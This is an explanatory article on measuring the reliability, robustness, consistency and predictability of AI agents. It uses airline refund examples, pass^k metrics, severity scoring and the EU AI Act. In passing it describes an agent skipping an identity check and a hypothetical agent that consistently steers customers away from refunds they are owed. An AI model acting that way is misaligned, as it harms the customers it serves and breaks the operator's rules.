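# Predictability, reliability and robustness as priorities in deploying AI

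## What reliability, robustness and predictability mean

An AI system is reliable if it keeps doing what its users need over many uses, robust if it copes when conditions change, and predictable if people can tell beforehand when it will fail. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and railway signals have worked with such properties for decades. AI developers mostly publish the share of tasks that a system completes on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. That share is the usual measure of capability, meaning what a system can do at its best. Two systems with equal capability can still differ so much in reliability, robustness and predictability that only one of them is fit to deploy.

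The question is most pressing for agents built on language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers make an agent by connecting the model to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, and letting it take several steps toward a goal. The definition of an agent is not settled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which emphasizes that the model directs its own process and its use of tools.

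The same input can produce different outputs because the software usually picks the next fragment of text partly at random, and because the arithmetic on a shared server can vary slightly even with that randomness switched off. One different word early on may lead an agent to run a different search, open a different page and, several steps later, reach a different result.

### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

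Suppose an airline tests two customer-service agents on 1,000 requests a day, and each resolves 800 correctly. The steady agent fails at all changes to group bookings, which make up a fifth of the requests, and at nothing else. The erratic agent has a one-in-five chance of failing at any request, so it may fail today at something it handled yesterday.

The airline can deploy the steady agent with a single rule that sends group bookings to a person. The agent handles the other 800 requests and gets them all right. No such rule exists for the erratic agent. If the airline sends 200 requests a day to its staff, by whatever criterion, the agent still fails at about 160 of the 800 it keeps. To catch those failures, a person has to check every answer before it takes effect. The agent is then only assisting staff, and the airline wanted automation with nobody checking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues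 (2026) make the same comparison in general terms in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University. When failures stay on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, developers can debug them and deployers can put guardrails around them, but neither is possible when the failures change from run to run.

The comparison depends on the airline being able to recognise a group booking from the request, before the agent starts work. If the failing tasks had nothing visible in common, knowing that they were always the same ones would help only when those exact tasks came back. The comparison also assumes that answers are hard to check, as with refund requests, which seldom come with a test that a program can run. Where a program can easily verify the result, as when a piece of code must pass a set of tests, the erratic agent may be the better choice, because it succeeds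 at least once in three independent attempts 99.2% of the time, while the steady agent still fails the same fifth of the tasks.

The two agents differ in consistency, which means getting the same result when someone repeats the same task under the same conditions. Consistency is different from success, since an agent that fails at everything is perfectly consistent. It is also not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be poorly suited to its job.

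### What engineers mean by reliability

Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The period matters because the chance of at least one failure grows with use. If an agent fails at one task in a hundred, and each failure is independent of the rest, its chance of completing ten tasks without a failure is about 90% (0.99^10). Over a hundred tasks, the chance falls to about 37%. The stated conditions, usually called operating conditions, are the range of users, inputs, tools and settings that the reliability claim covers. A failure rate measured on neatly typed English requests does not establish the rate for angry requests dictated in Portuguese.

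Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to AI agents because it depends on three things that are missing. First, it is unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. Second, the mix of demands is open-ended, since the agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when it was designed. Third, operating conditions shift as software, data and users change. They therefore offer their own measures as a working substitute until the formal theory is developed.

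The objection is strongest against an agent that accepts any task from any user. Much of the classical definition still applies when an airline limits its agent to the airline's own bookings, because the airline can define failure, sample the requests it actually receives and keep the agent's tools fixed.

Much of the vocabulary for failure itself comes from a 2004 taxonomy by four computer scientists. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, place reliability inside a wider property, dependability. A system is dependable if it avoids failures more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. Dependability has five attributes:

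- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

The taxonomy also separates faults, errors and failures, words that people use loosely. Suppose a model tends to read "03/04" as 4 March. That tendency is a fault, and it stays dormant until a customer writes 3 April in the European way. The fault then produces an error, which is a wrong date in the agent's working notes. If the agent checks its notes against the booking and corrects them, nobody outside notices. If it rebooks the customer for the wrong day, the service is no longer correct, and only then has a failure occurred. A system can also fail while fully meeting its specification, if the specification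 describes the job badly. This is a real risk for agents, whose specification is often a page of ordinary prose.

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can trigger it again at will, and elusive if they cannot. In those terms, the steady agent has a solid fault and the erratic agent an elusive one. Most faults that remain in large, complex software after testing are also elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. An agent built on a language model differs from ordinary software in that chance usually affects every step.

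Severity is how much harm a failure does. Avižienis and colleagues grade it from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Engineers usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each grade. An average success rate does not show severity. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that are both 80% accurate. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong subfolder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

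### From aircraft and reactors to AI agents

To decide what to measure in agents, the Princeton group surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and several other industries where failures can kill. They found the same four concerns under different names, and made these concerns the four dimensions of their scheme.

The idea of consistency comes from rules such as the aviation software standard that requires deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. Nuclear safety systems must also act reproducibly within tight timing margins. Measuring an agent's consistency means checking whether repeated runs end in the same outcome, follow similar steps, and use similar amounts of time and money.

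The idea of robustness is modelled on environmental testing, in which engineers expose aircraft electronics to heat, vibration and lightning, and on a car-safety standard about sensors that reach their limits even though every part works as designed. The principle is that performance should decline gradually rather than collapse suddenly. AI agents face more ordinary disruptions, such as a tool that times out, a database that returns its fields in a new order, or a customer who writes "end my plan" where the test said "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their scheme. The 2004 taxonomy covers them, since it defines robustness as dependability in the face of external faults and counts an attack as a malicious external fault. A deployer whose agent reads strangers' emails needs this wider definition, under which a robust system maintains its performance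 when its inputs, tools or surroundings change, or when someone attacks it.

The main example of predictability is nuclear risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a plant can fail and estimate the probability of each. Many safety systems also switch to a restricted safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold.

The scheme's remaining dimension is safety, which here means only limits on the harm that failures do. Aviation certification, for example, aims to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, but allows less severe failures to be more frequent. "Severity" is a clearer name for this dimension, because "AI safety" refers to a much larger subject. The Princeton group keep it out of their overall score because an average could give a high score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining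 1%.

A reliability profile gives separate scores of this kind instead of one accuracy figure. The group concede that their choice of dimensions is a matter of judgement and that other people could divide reliability differently. They omit availability and maintainability because those depend more on the servers and surrounding software than on how the agent behaves, but an organisation about to rely on an agent will want to know about both. The scheme does not depend on the group's test results, in which reliability improved much less than accuracy.

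### Where usage differs

The Princeton group use "reliability" for the whole family of properties. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes accuracy as how often an agent fails and reliability as how it fails. This differs from the classical definition of reliability, which centres on the failure rate. Under the group's definition, an agent that always fails can still score well for consistency, so a deployer needs to know the success rate as well as the reliability profile.

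Standards bodies also define reliability differently. ISO/IEC (2023) refers to a quality model for AI systems in which robustness is one part of reliability. In contrast, a proposal on the Bureau of Indian Standards website limits reliability to failure-free operation for a given time in a given context, and states that assessing it does not show whether an output is correct, safe or robust. A related Indian draft defines reliability in terms of consistency. A trustworthiness vocabulary from ISO/IEC (2022) has two separate entries for "reliability".

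A supplier who advertises "99.9% reliable" may therefore mean that the service is online 99.9% of the time, that it answers correctly that often, or that it gives the same answer when asked twice. The most useful definition for deployment decisions is close to the classical one. A system is reliable if it consistently does what is required under stated operating conditions. By that standard, the erratic agent is unreliable, while the steady agent is reliable as long as the stated conditions exclude group bookings.

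The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its guidance on managing AI risk. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". It defines robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including unanticipated uses, in which the system should at least keep harm to people low. NIST treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other characteristics of a trustworthy system. Predictability is not one of those characteristics, though the chapter makes a related point that people may need to step in where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. The chapter is part of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which NIST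 is now revising. The White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not affect these definitions.

"Predictability" has two meanings, both used in the Princeton paper. In the first, the system warns that it may fail, by stating low confidence or handing the task to a person. In the second, outsiders know the ways in which it fails. Either can exist without the other. The steady agent might report complete confidence in every group booking it is about to mishandle, yet airline staff who know the pattern would still foresee each failure. Another agent's failures might follow no pattern that anyone can describe, even though its stated confidence drops before each one. Predictability in the broad sense is how well either the system or someone observing it can tell in advance when the system will fail.

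Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. The erratic agent would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 80% confidence on every request, but the airline couldn't use that confidence to choose which answers to check. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks that succeed than on those that fail.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. For example, an agent could consistently and robustly steer every customer away from refunds they were owed, doing so on every run and however they worded the request.

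## Setting the requirement before testing

Judging whether a system is reliable requires a written statement of what it must do. This requirement should specify what counts as a failure and under which operating conditions, how severe each kind of failure is, and how often each kind may happen. The team should write it before the first test, because after seeing its agent score 96%, it can easily come to believe that 95% was always the target, or that the awkward failures were never part of the agent's job. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises financial firms to set the minimum acceptable results before running any tests.

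### A refund agent with 10,000 requests a month

Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the booking, applies the fare rules, and pays, refuses or passes the case to staff. Nobody checks its decisions. In a pilot, it gets 98% of requests right. At that rate, it would fail 200 times a month. If one in 20 of those failures is a payment to the wrong person or in the wrong amount, the airline would make 10 wrong payments a month.

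The airline has to decide whether handovers to staff count as failures. If they all count, the developers will tune the agent to guess instead, but if none do, an agent that hands over every request has a perfect record. The airline can avoid both problems by setting a separate limit on needless handovers.

An agent can also fail while producing the correct outcome. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer and no harm follows, but a stranger who guessed a reference could gain access the same way. Their rules for such an agent also forbid it to reveal other customers' data, change a booking without the customer's confirmation, or pay a refund above $500 without a supervisor. Breaking any of these rules should count as a failure even when the customer gets the right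 refund.

Wrong advice belongs on the list too. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. A database query that times out, however, is not a failure if it works on the second attempt and the customer gets the right answer on time.

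The operating conditions for the refund agent might be requests by email or chat, in English, about individual tickets bought directly from the airline. They should also include how the airline has built the agent. Hsu and colleagues tie any reliability claim to a particular model version, set of tools, access permissions and surrounding software. The same product poses a different risk in a test environment with read-only access than with live access to the payment system.

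With those decisions made, the airline can set a limit for each kind of failure. The figures here are only an illustration.

| Kind of failure | Severity | Most allowed per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Needless handover to staff, or a late answer | low | 150 |
| Refusal of a refund the customer was owed, or wrong advice | medium | 20 |
| Skipped identity check, with no harm done | medium | 5 |
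| Wrong payment | high | 1 |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | high | 0.1 (one in 100,000) |

A real airline would set its limits according to what each failure costs and how often its own staff make the same mistakes. The limits in this example add up to about 176 failures a month, so an agent that succeeds 98.2% of the time could meet them. The pilot agent's success rate is close to that, but it makes ten times the permitted number of wrong payments. If one failure in 20 were still a wrong payment, the agent would need to succeed 99.8% of the time to make only one wrong payment a month. A software rule that blocks any refund larger than the ticket price might be a cheaper way to prevent many of these errors.

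### How errors add up over a task

The agent takes many steps to resolve one request, so a small error rate at each step can become a large one for the whole task. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability *p^n*.

| Success rate per step | Success rate over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
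| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

The success rate each step needs is the *n*th root of the target for the whole task, where *n* is the number of steps. A 99% target over 20 steps requires 0.99^(1/20), or about 99.95%, per step. When error rates are small, the error rate for the whole task is roughly the error rate per step multiplied by the number of steps.

The steps are rarely independent. Suppose the agent misreads 1% of requests, gets every step wrong on those and makes no mistakes on the rest. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole task, compared with the 82% the formula gives. If instead no request has more than one error, a task of 20 steps at 99% succeeds 80% of the time. So for steps this reliable, the formula is close to the worst case. It can still give too high a figure if the airline measured each step separately on clean inputs, because a step may do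 worse when it receives a wrong date from the previous one. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long sessions as an open research question.

The problem can spread when agents use one another's output. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the same research group sent to NIST in March, warns that later agents may accept an earlier agent's mistaken output as a premise. The resulting failures are hard to trace.

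Multiplying the success rates of each step underestimates how often an agent completes a task if the agent can recover from errors. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, but the agent notices and repairs nine in ten errors before moving on. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 5% to 0.5% per step, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%.

An agent can recover from an error only if it notices while there is still time to undo it. A failed database query produces an error message, and a second attempt often succeeds, but an agent that misreads a fare rule gets no message and may well misread it again. Once the money has left the airline's account, the airline may not be able to get it back even if the agent notices the mistake. The formula is therefore a fair guide to silent or irreversible errors, but a poor one to errors that the agent can see and retry. The airline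 should measure success on whole requests and use the formula to see which steps need the most work. Evaluators of general-purpose models also measure whole tasks. They report a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate.

### Why severe failures need their own limit

Rabanser and colleagues combine the frequency and the severity of failures in one score:

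1 − P(violation) × E(severity)

P(violation) is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks at least one of its rules. E(severity) is the average severity across those tasks, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.0. If the agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts. An agent that never breaks a rule scores 1.

One refund agent might commit a medium-severity violation in 2% of requests, for a score of 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. Another might commit a high-severity violation in 1% of requests, for a score of 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99. In a month with 10,000 requests, the first agent skips 200 identity checks and the second makes 100 wrong payments. Most airlines would prefer one agent to the other, even though their scores are equal.

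The scale is part of the problem because one disaster counts as much as four trivial errors. Weighting severe failures more heavily would help, but under any weighting a drop in small failures can offset a rise in large ones. Very rare disasters also barely lower the score. An agent whose only mistake was emptying the airline's refund account once in 10,000 requests would score 0.9999.

The Princeton group therefore treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Hsu and colleagues use pass-or-fail conditions that they call floors. If an agent fails a safety floor, the firm cannot make the reliability claim, however good its average performance. The airline's limit of one wrong payment per 10,000 requests works the same way.

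The score also counts only broken rules, so an agent that refused every refund might still score 1. The Princeton group used a language model to find and grade the violations, and they acknowledge that this judge may be unreliable too. In their tests on simulated airline customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and severe violations were rare.

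### Target rates in aviation and industry

Other industries have targets similar to aviation's, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The worse the consequences of a dangerous failure, the higher the level a system needs. A higher level requires a lower failure rate and a stricter development process.

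The strictest level is SIL 4. For a system that acts only in an emergency, the SIL 4 band runs from one dangerous failure in 100,000 emergencies to one in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as less than one in 100,000, which is the lower edge of that band. For a system that works continuously, the band runs from one dangerous failure in a billion hours to one in 100 million, close to the aviation target.

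The airline's limit of one wrong payment in 10,000 requests is nearly as strict per use as SIL 4 for an emergency system, but it allows failures far more often because the refund agent acts far more often. At that rate, an emergency shutdown system needed once a year would fail about once in 10,000 years. The refund agent acts 10,000 times a month, so it would make one wrong payment a month on average. The airline should set its limit both per request and per month, because if traffic doubles, wrong payments double even though the rate per request stays the same.

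IEC 61508 sets failure rates for the protective system, not for the plant it protects. The airline could likewise put a separate program between the agent and the bank to check every payment. If the agent proposes 10 wrong payments a month and the program stops nine of them, the airline meets its limit without a better agent.

For autonomous agents in critical infrastructure, the response from Princeton University suggests a success rate of "three to five nines", meaning 99.9% to 99.999%. The group judged in March 2026 that no agent came close. At the refund agent's volume, that range means between 10 failures a month and one every ten months. An airline would need very many trials to show that its agent had reached the upper end. A success rate also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. If an agent succeeded 99.9% of the time and all its failures were wrong payments, it would make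 10 wrong payments a month, as many as the pilot agent makes with a 98% success rate.

### Why automation needs a higher bar than assistance

All these figures assume automation, meaning that the agent pays without asking anyone. If a member of staff approves each payment first, the agent is only assisting, and a much weaker agent may be acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. They credit human review for the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, which are far from perfectly reliable.

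The number of wrong payments that go out is the number the agent proposes multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. If the agent proposes ten wrong payments a month and the reviewer catches nine, one goes out. To match that without a reviewer, the agent would have to propose only one wrong payment a month.

However, reviewers are costly, and they get used to approving requests. At two minutes each, 10,000 requests would take 333 hours a month, about two full-time jobs. Only one request in 1,000 would lead to a wrong payment, so a reviewer would approve hundreds of sound decisions for each one that should be stopped. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research in which people who supervise a competent automated system become slow, disengaged and prone to approve by reflex. The researchers would therefore judge an agent's autonomy by its approval logs. If staff accept every proposal almost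 at once and never edit or reject one, the firm should treat the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Hsu and colleagues also describe a way to measure how often reviewers catch errors. The firm inserts harmless but wrong proposals, blocks them before they take effect, and counts how many the reviewers notice.

Hsu and colleagues point out that an automatic system with a well-tested safe state can be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person to take over. The requirement also depends on what the agent can do. Leaving aside how sensitive the data are, they consider an autonomous agent with read-only access less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The airline might let the agent issue small refunds by itself and send any above $500 to a supervisor. It would then have to measure how often the supervisor catches mistakes.

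### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal requirement on these properties leaves the numbers open. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers what the Act calls high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such a system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The article sets no thresholds. It has these main requirements:

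- The instructions for use must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it deals with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
- Developers must guard against feedback loops if the system keeps learning after release, so that its biased outputs do not shape its later behaviour.
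- The system must withstand attackers who exploit its weaknesses, for example by tampering with its training data or feeding it inputs that cause mistakes.

The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It does not require separate figures on how often results change between repeated runs, or on how well the system's stated confidence predicts its failures. A deployer who wants those figures should include a requirement for them in the contract with the supplier.

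Many agents will fall outside Article 15. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The refund agent probably belongs to neither group, but an agent that assessed customers' credit before letting them pay in instalments might well count as high-risk.

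Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For agents already on the market, coverage will depend largely on whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change. The same amendments connect Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. If a high-risk system falls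 under both laws and meets the latter's conditions, its cybersecurity counts as sufficient under the AI Act.

### The supporting standards

The EU expects technical standards to explain what an "appropriate level" means in practice. The European Files reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The work fell behind schedule, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft had gone well. Comments from that consultation are then left for the next version.

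By July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published their quality management standard, EN 18286, which deals with how a company runs its processes. Those on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and human oversight were still drafts, according to a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). None of the published European standards it lists covers how to measure accuracy or robustness. The international bodies ISO and IEC had published a series on the robustness of neural networks but were still working on methods for evaluating language systems and on the functional safety of AI.

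After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it and then submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the standard is listed, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the matching requirements of the Act. Without a listed standard, a company has to justify its own choice of measures and thresholds.

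### A reliability claim for agents in finance

The Agent Reliability Profile, a September 2026 proposal for the financial sector, comes closer to a complete written requirement. Hsu and colleagues, several of whom work with the AI benchmarking non-profit MLCommons, proposed it partly because of a gap in US supervision. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies had excluded AI agents from their guidance on model risk.

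Each Profile makes a claim about one deployed agent: it works reliably within a stated boundary. The firm describes the boundary in four parts.

- Autonomy has five tiers, from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits.
- The operating domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure.
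- Actions fall into 12 classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo. The firm lists the classes it permits and those it forbids.
- Controls include spending caps, approval steps, logs and a way to halt the agent.

The claim for the airline's refund agent might be that it works reliably at tier T4 on refunds for individual tickets requested in English. The agent is allowed to read bookings, calculate refunds and pay up to $500 to the original card. It is not allowed to change bookings or pay into any other account, and software blocks both. The airline could disprove this claim by finding a single payment to another account, but a claim that the agent is "highly reliable" would be hard to disprove.

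The evidence for a Profile comes at three levels. At the lowest level, the firm compiles its own documents and settings but tests nothing. At the middle level, it tests the agent in its own environment. At the highest level, an independent assessor runs those tests. The Profile takes the level of its weakest part, so good evidence about the spending cap cannot make up for an untested claim about human approval. The Profile's claim also expires after a set time, which in the worked examples is a month, or less if the model, the tools or the controls change materially.

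The Profile is still a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues have yet to show that it predicts real incidents. They acknowledge that firms have an incentive to describe their own agents favourably, and the lower two levels rest on self-assessment. The worked examples forbid some failures outright, such as invented facts in a report on suspected financial crime. They also require an agent to recognise requests outside its domain at a rate "above the mandatory threshold", but they don't specify that threshold or how many times to repeat each test, so a firm that adopts the format has to choose both numbers itself.

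## Measuring consistency by repeating the same task

The airline's steady agent always fails at group bookings, while its erratic one fails at random. Both get about 80% of the requests right in a single round of tests, so testers can tell them apart only by giving each agent the same request again.

To find it, the airline might pick 100 requests that match its operating conditions and have its staff agree on the right outcome for each. Testers then run every request *K* times under identical conditions, so *K* = 5 means 500 runs. A run succeeds only if the agent meets the written requirement in full. For each run, testers record whether it succeeded, which steps the agent took, and how much time and money it used.

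To keep the conditions identical, testers have to restore the booking database after each run, or the customer will already have the refund when the second run starts. They should start a fresh session each time and use the model version, instructions, tools and randomness settings that the agent will have in service. If another language model plays the customer, its instructions must stay fixed too. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, gave simulated customers different personalities and found that the success rate on the same task was 50% with some and 100% with others. Their test of a customer-support agent covered only 19 conversations, but it shows how a tester could mistake a change in the customer for inconsistency in the agent.

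### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise the repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Agarwal and colleagues trace pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

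pass^k = p^k

Testers work out each measure task by task and then average over the tasks. With five attempts, the airline's two agents come out like this:

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Erratic | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |

For the steady agent, *p* is 1 on four-fifths of the tasks and 0 on the rest, so repeating a task never changes the result. For the erratic agent, *p* is 0.8 on every task. It almost always succeeds at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.2^5), but it succeeds five times in a row only about a third of the time (0.8^5). The difference shows up only if the tester raises *p* to the fifth power for each task and then averages, because averaging first gives 0.80^5, or 0.33, for both agents.

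Pass^5 measures how reliably an agent handles the same request five times, not five different requests. If five customers arrive with requests drawn at random, the chance that all five get the right result is 0.33 with either agent. The steady agent's advantage is that the airline can learn which requests not to give it.

In practice nobody knows *p*, and testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the standard estimate is:

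pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, it gives 56/252, or 0.22. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The formula with C(c, k) is right on average, although its result for any one task can be far off. The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, which would give 0.8^5 = 0.33 in the same example, produces estimates that are too high on average. This is because, when the power is high, lucky results raise the estimate more than equally unlucky ones lower it. With ten runs per task, the simpler method would average 0.41 for the erratic agent, whose true value is 0.33.

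### Scoring consistency separately from success

An agent that fails at everything has a pass^k of zero, yet it is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score for consistency alone, whatever the success rate. For each task they take the observed success rate *p* over *K* runs and compute:

(2p − 1)²

Each task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The overall score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. This variance is at most 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent's true score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, the same as for an agent that succeeds at random 20% of the time.

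The score comes out too high when each task is run only a few times. An agent whose result on every task is a coin flip should score 0, but five flips cannot split evenly. Of the 32 possible sequences, 20 split three to two, for a score of 0.04; ten split four to one, for a score of 0.36; and in two all five flips agree, for a score of 1. The average is 0.2. It would be 0.33 with three runs per task and 0.1 with ten, so an agent can look more consistent simply because its developer ran each task fewer times.

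In general the excess is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, which raises the erratic agent's score from 0.36 to 0.49 on average when *K* is 5. Testers can remove this excess by multiplying the variance term by *K*/(*K* − 1) before subtracting it from 1. A single task may then get a negative score, but the average over many tasks is right.

The *Methodology* page on the Princeton group's website uses a different formula. It divides the variance between runs by the task's own *p*(1 − *p*), whereas the paper divides by the fixed maximum of 0.25. The page describes a sliding scale, but its formula gives a task 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if even one differs. This is because the variance, with the usual small-sample correction, is slightly larger than *p*(1 − *p*) whenever runs differ. The erratic agent would score 0.33 over five runs, and its score would keep falling as testers added more. The same agent can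 therefore have a consistency of 0.49, 0.36 or 0.33. A deployer comparing two suppliers' figures needs to know the formula and the number of runs behind each.

### Consistency of steps and cost

Two runs can end in the same refund after different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues compare these sequences in two ways. The first measure compares how often each type of action occurs in each run, ignoring the order. The second counts the edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence.

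Suppose the refund agent normally looks up the booking, checks the customer's identity, checks the fare rules and pays. In a second run, it checks the fare rules before the identity. Both runs contain the same actions, so the first comparison gives perfect consistency. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four steps, so the second comparison gives 0.5. In a third run, the agent skips the identity check, which is one edit from the normal run and gives a score of 0.75. By this measure, the run with the security lapse is closer to normal than the run with a harmless change of order. The airline can use the score to detect that the sequence varies, but someone still has to read the logs to see whether the variation matters.

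Varying routes also make an agent harder to audit for compliance and change how it can fail. The paper's formulas include failed runs, but Princeton compares only successful ones on its website, because failures may differ for unrelated reasons. Without failed runs, an agent that succeeds in one way and fails in twenty different ways can get a high score.

Testers can also look for where in a task results begin to vary. Agarwal and colleagues save the state of a run at each required step, then restart the agent from there, eight times by default. In a test of five tasks, the estimated chance of success from the weakest of these points was 0.375, before the researchers interfered with anything.

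The last part of the consistency score measures how much resource use varies between runs. For each resource, such as money, time or tool calls, testers divide the standard deviation over repeated runs by the mean. They average these ratios to get *v*, and the score is e^(−v). If five runs of a refund request cost 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 cents, the mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the score is e^(−1), or 0.37. Runs that cost 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 cents have the same mean but score 0.93. Variation as large as in the first set makes it hard to budget or to promise customers a reply within a given time.

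Rabanser and colleagues weight outcomes, steps and cost equally in the overall consistency score. An agent whose results vary a great deal can therefore raise its score by having repeatable costs. Few airlines would accept repeatable costs as compensation for inconsistent results, so the three parts are more useful separately.

The group suggest leaving the steps out of the score for open-ended creative work, where variety is welcome. Variety also helps when a program can check each answer, so pass@k is a more useful measure there.

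### Why answers vary even with the randomness off

Most of the variation between runs comes from the random choice of each token (a word or word fragment). A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. The AI company Thinking Machines explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

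Part of the explanation is that computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

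The order of additions varies because a server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in an order suited to the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would produce the same output, but a single user controls only one of them. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. However, when Thinking Machines ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last digit.

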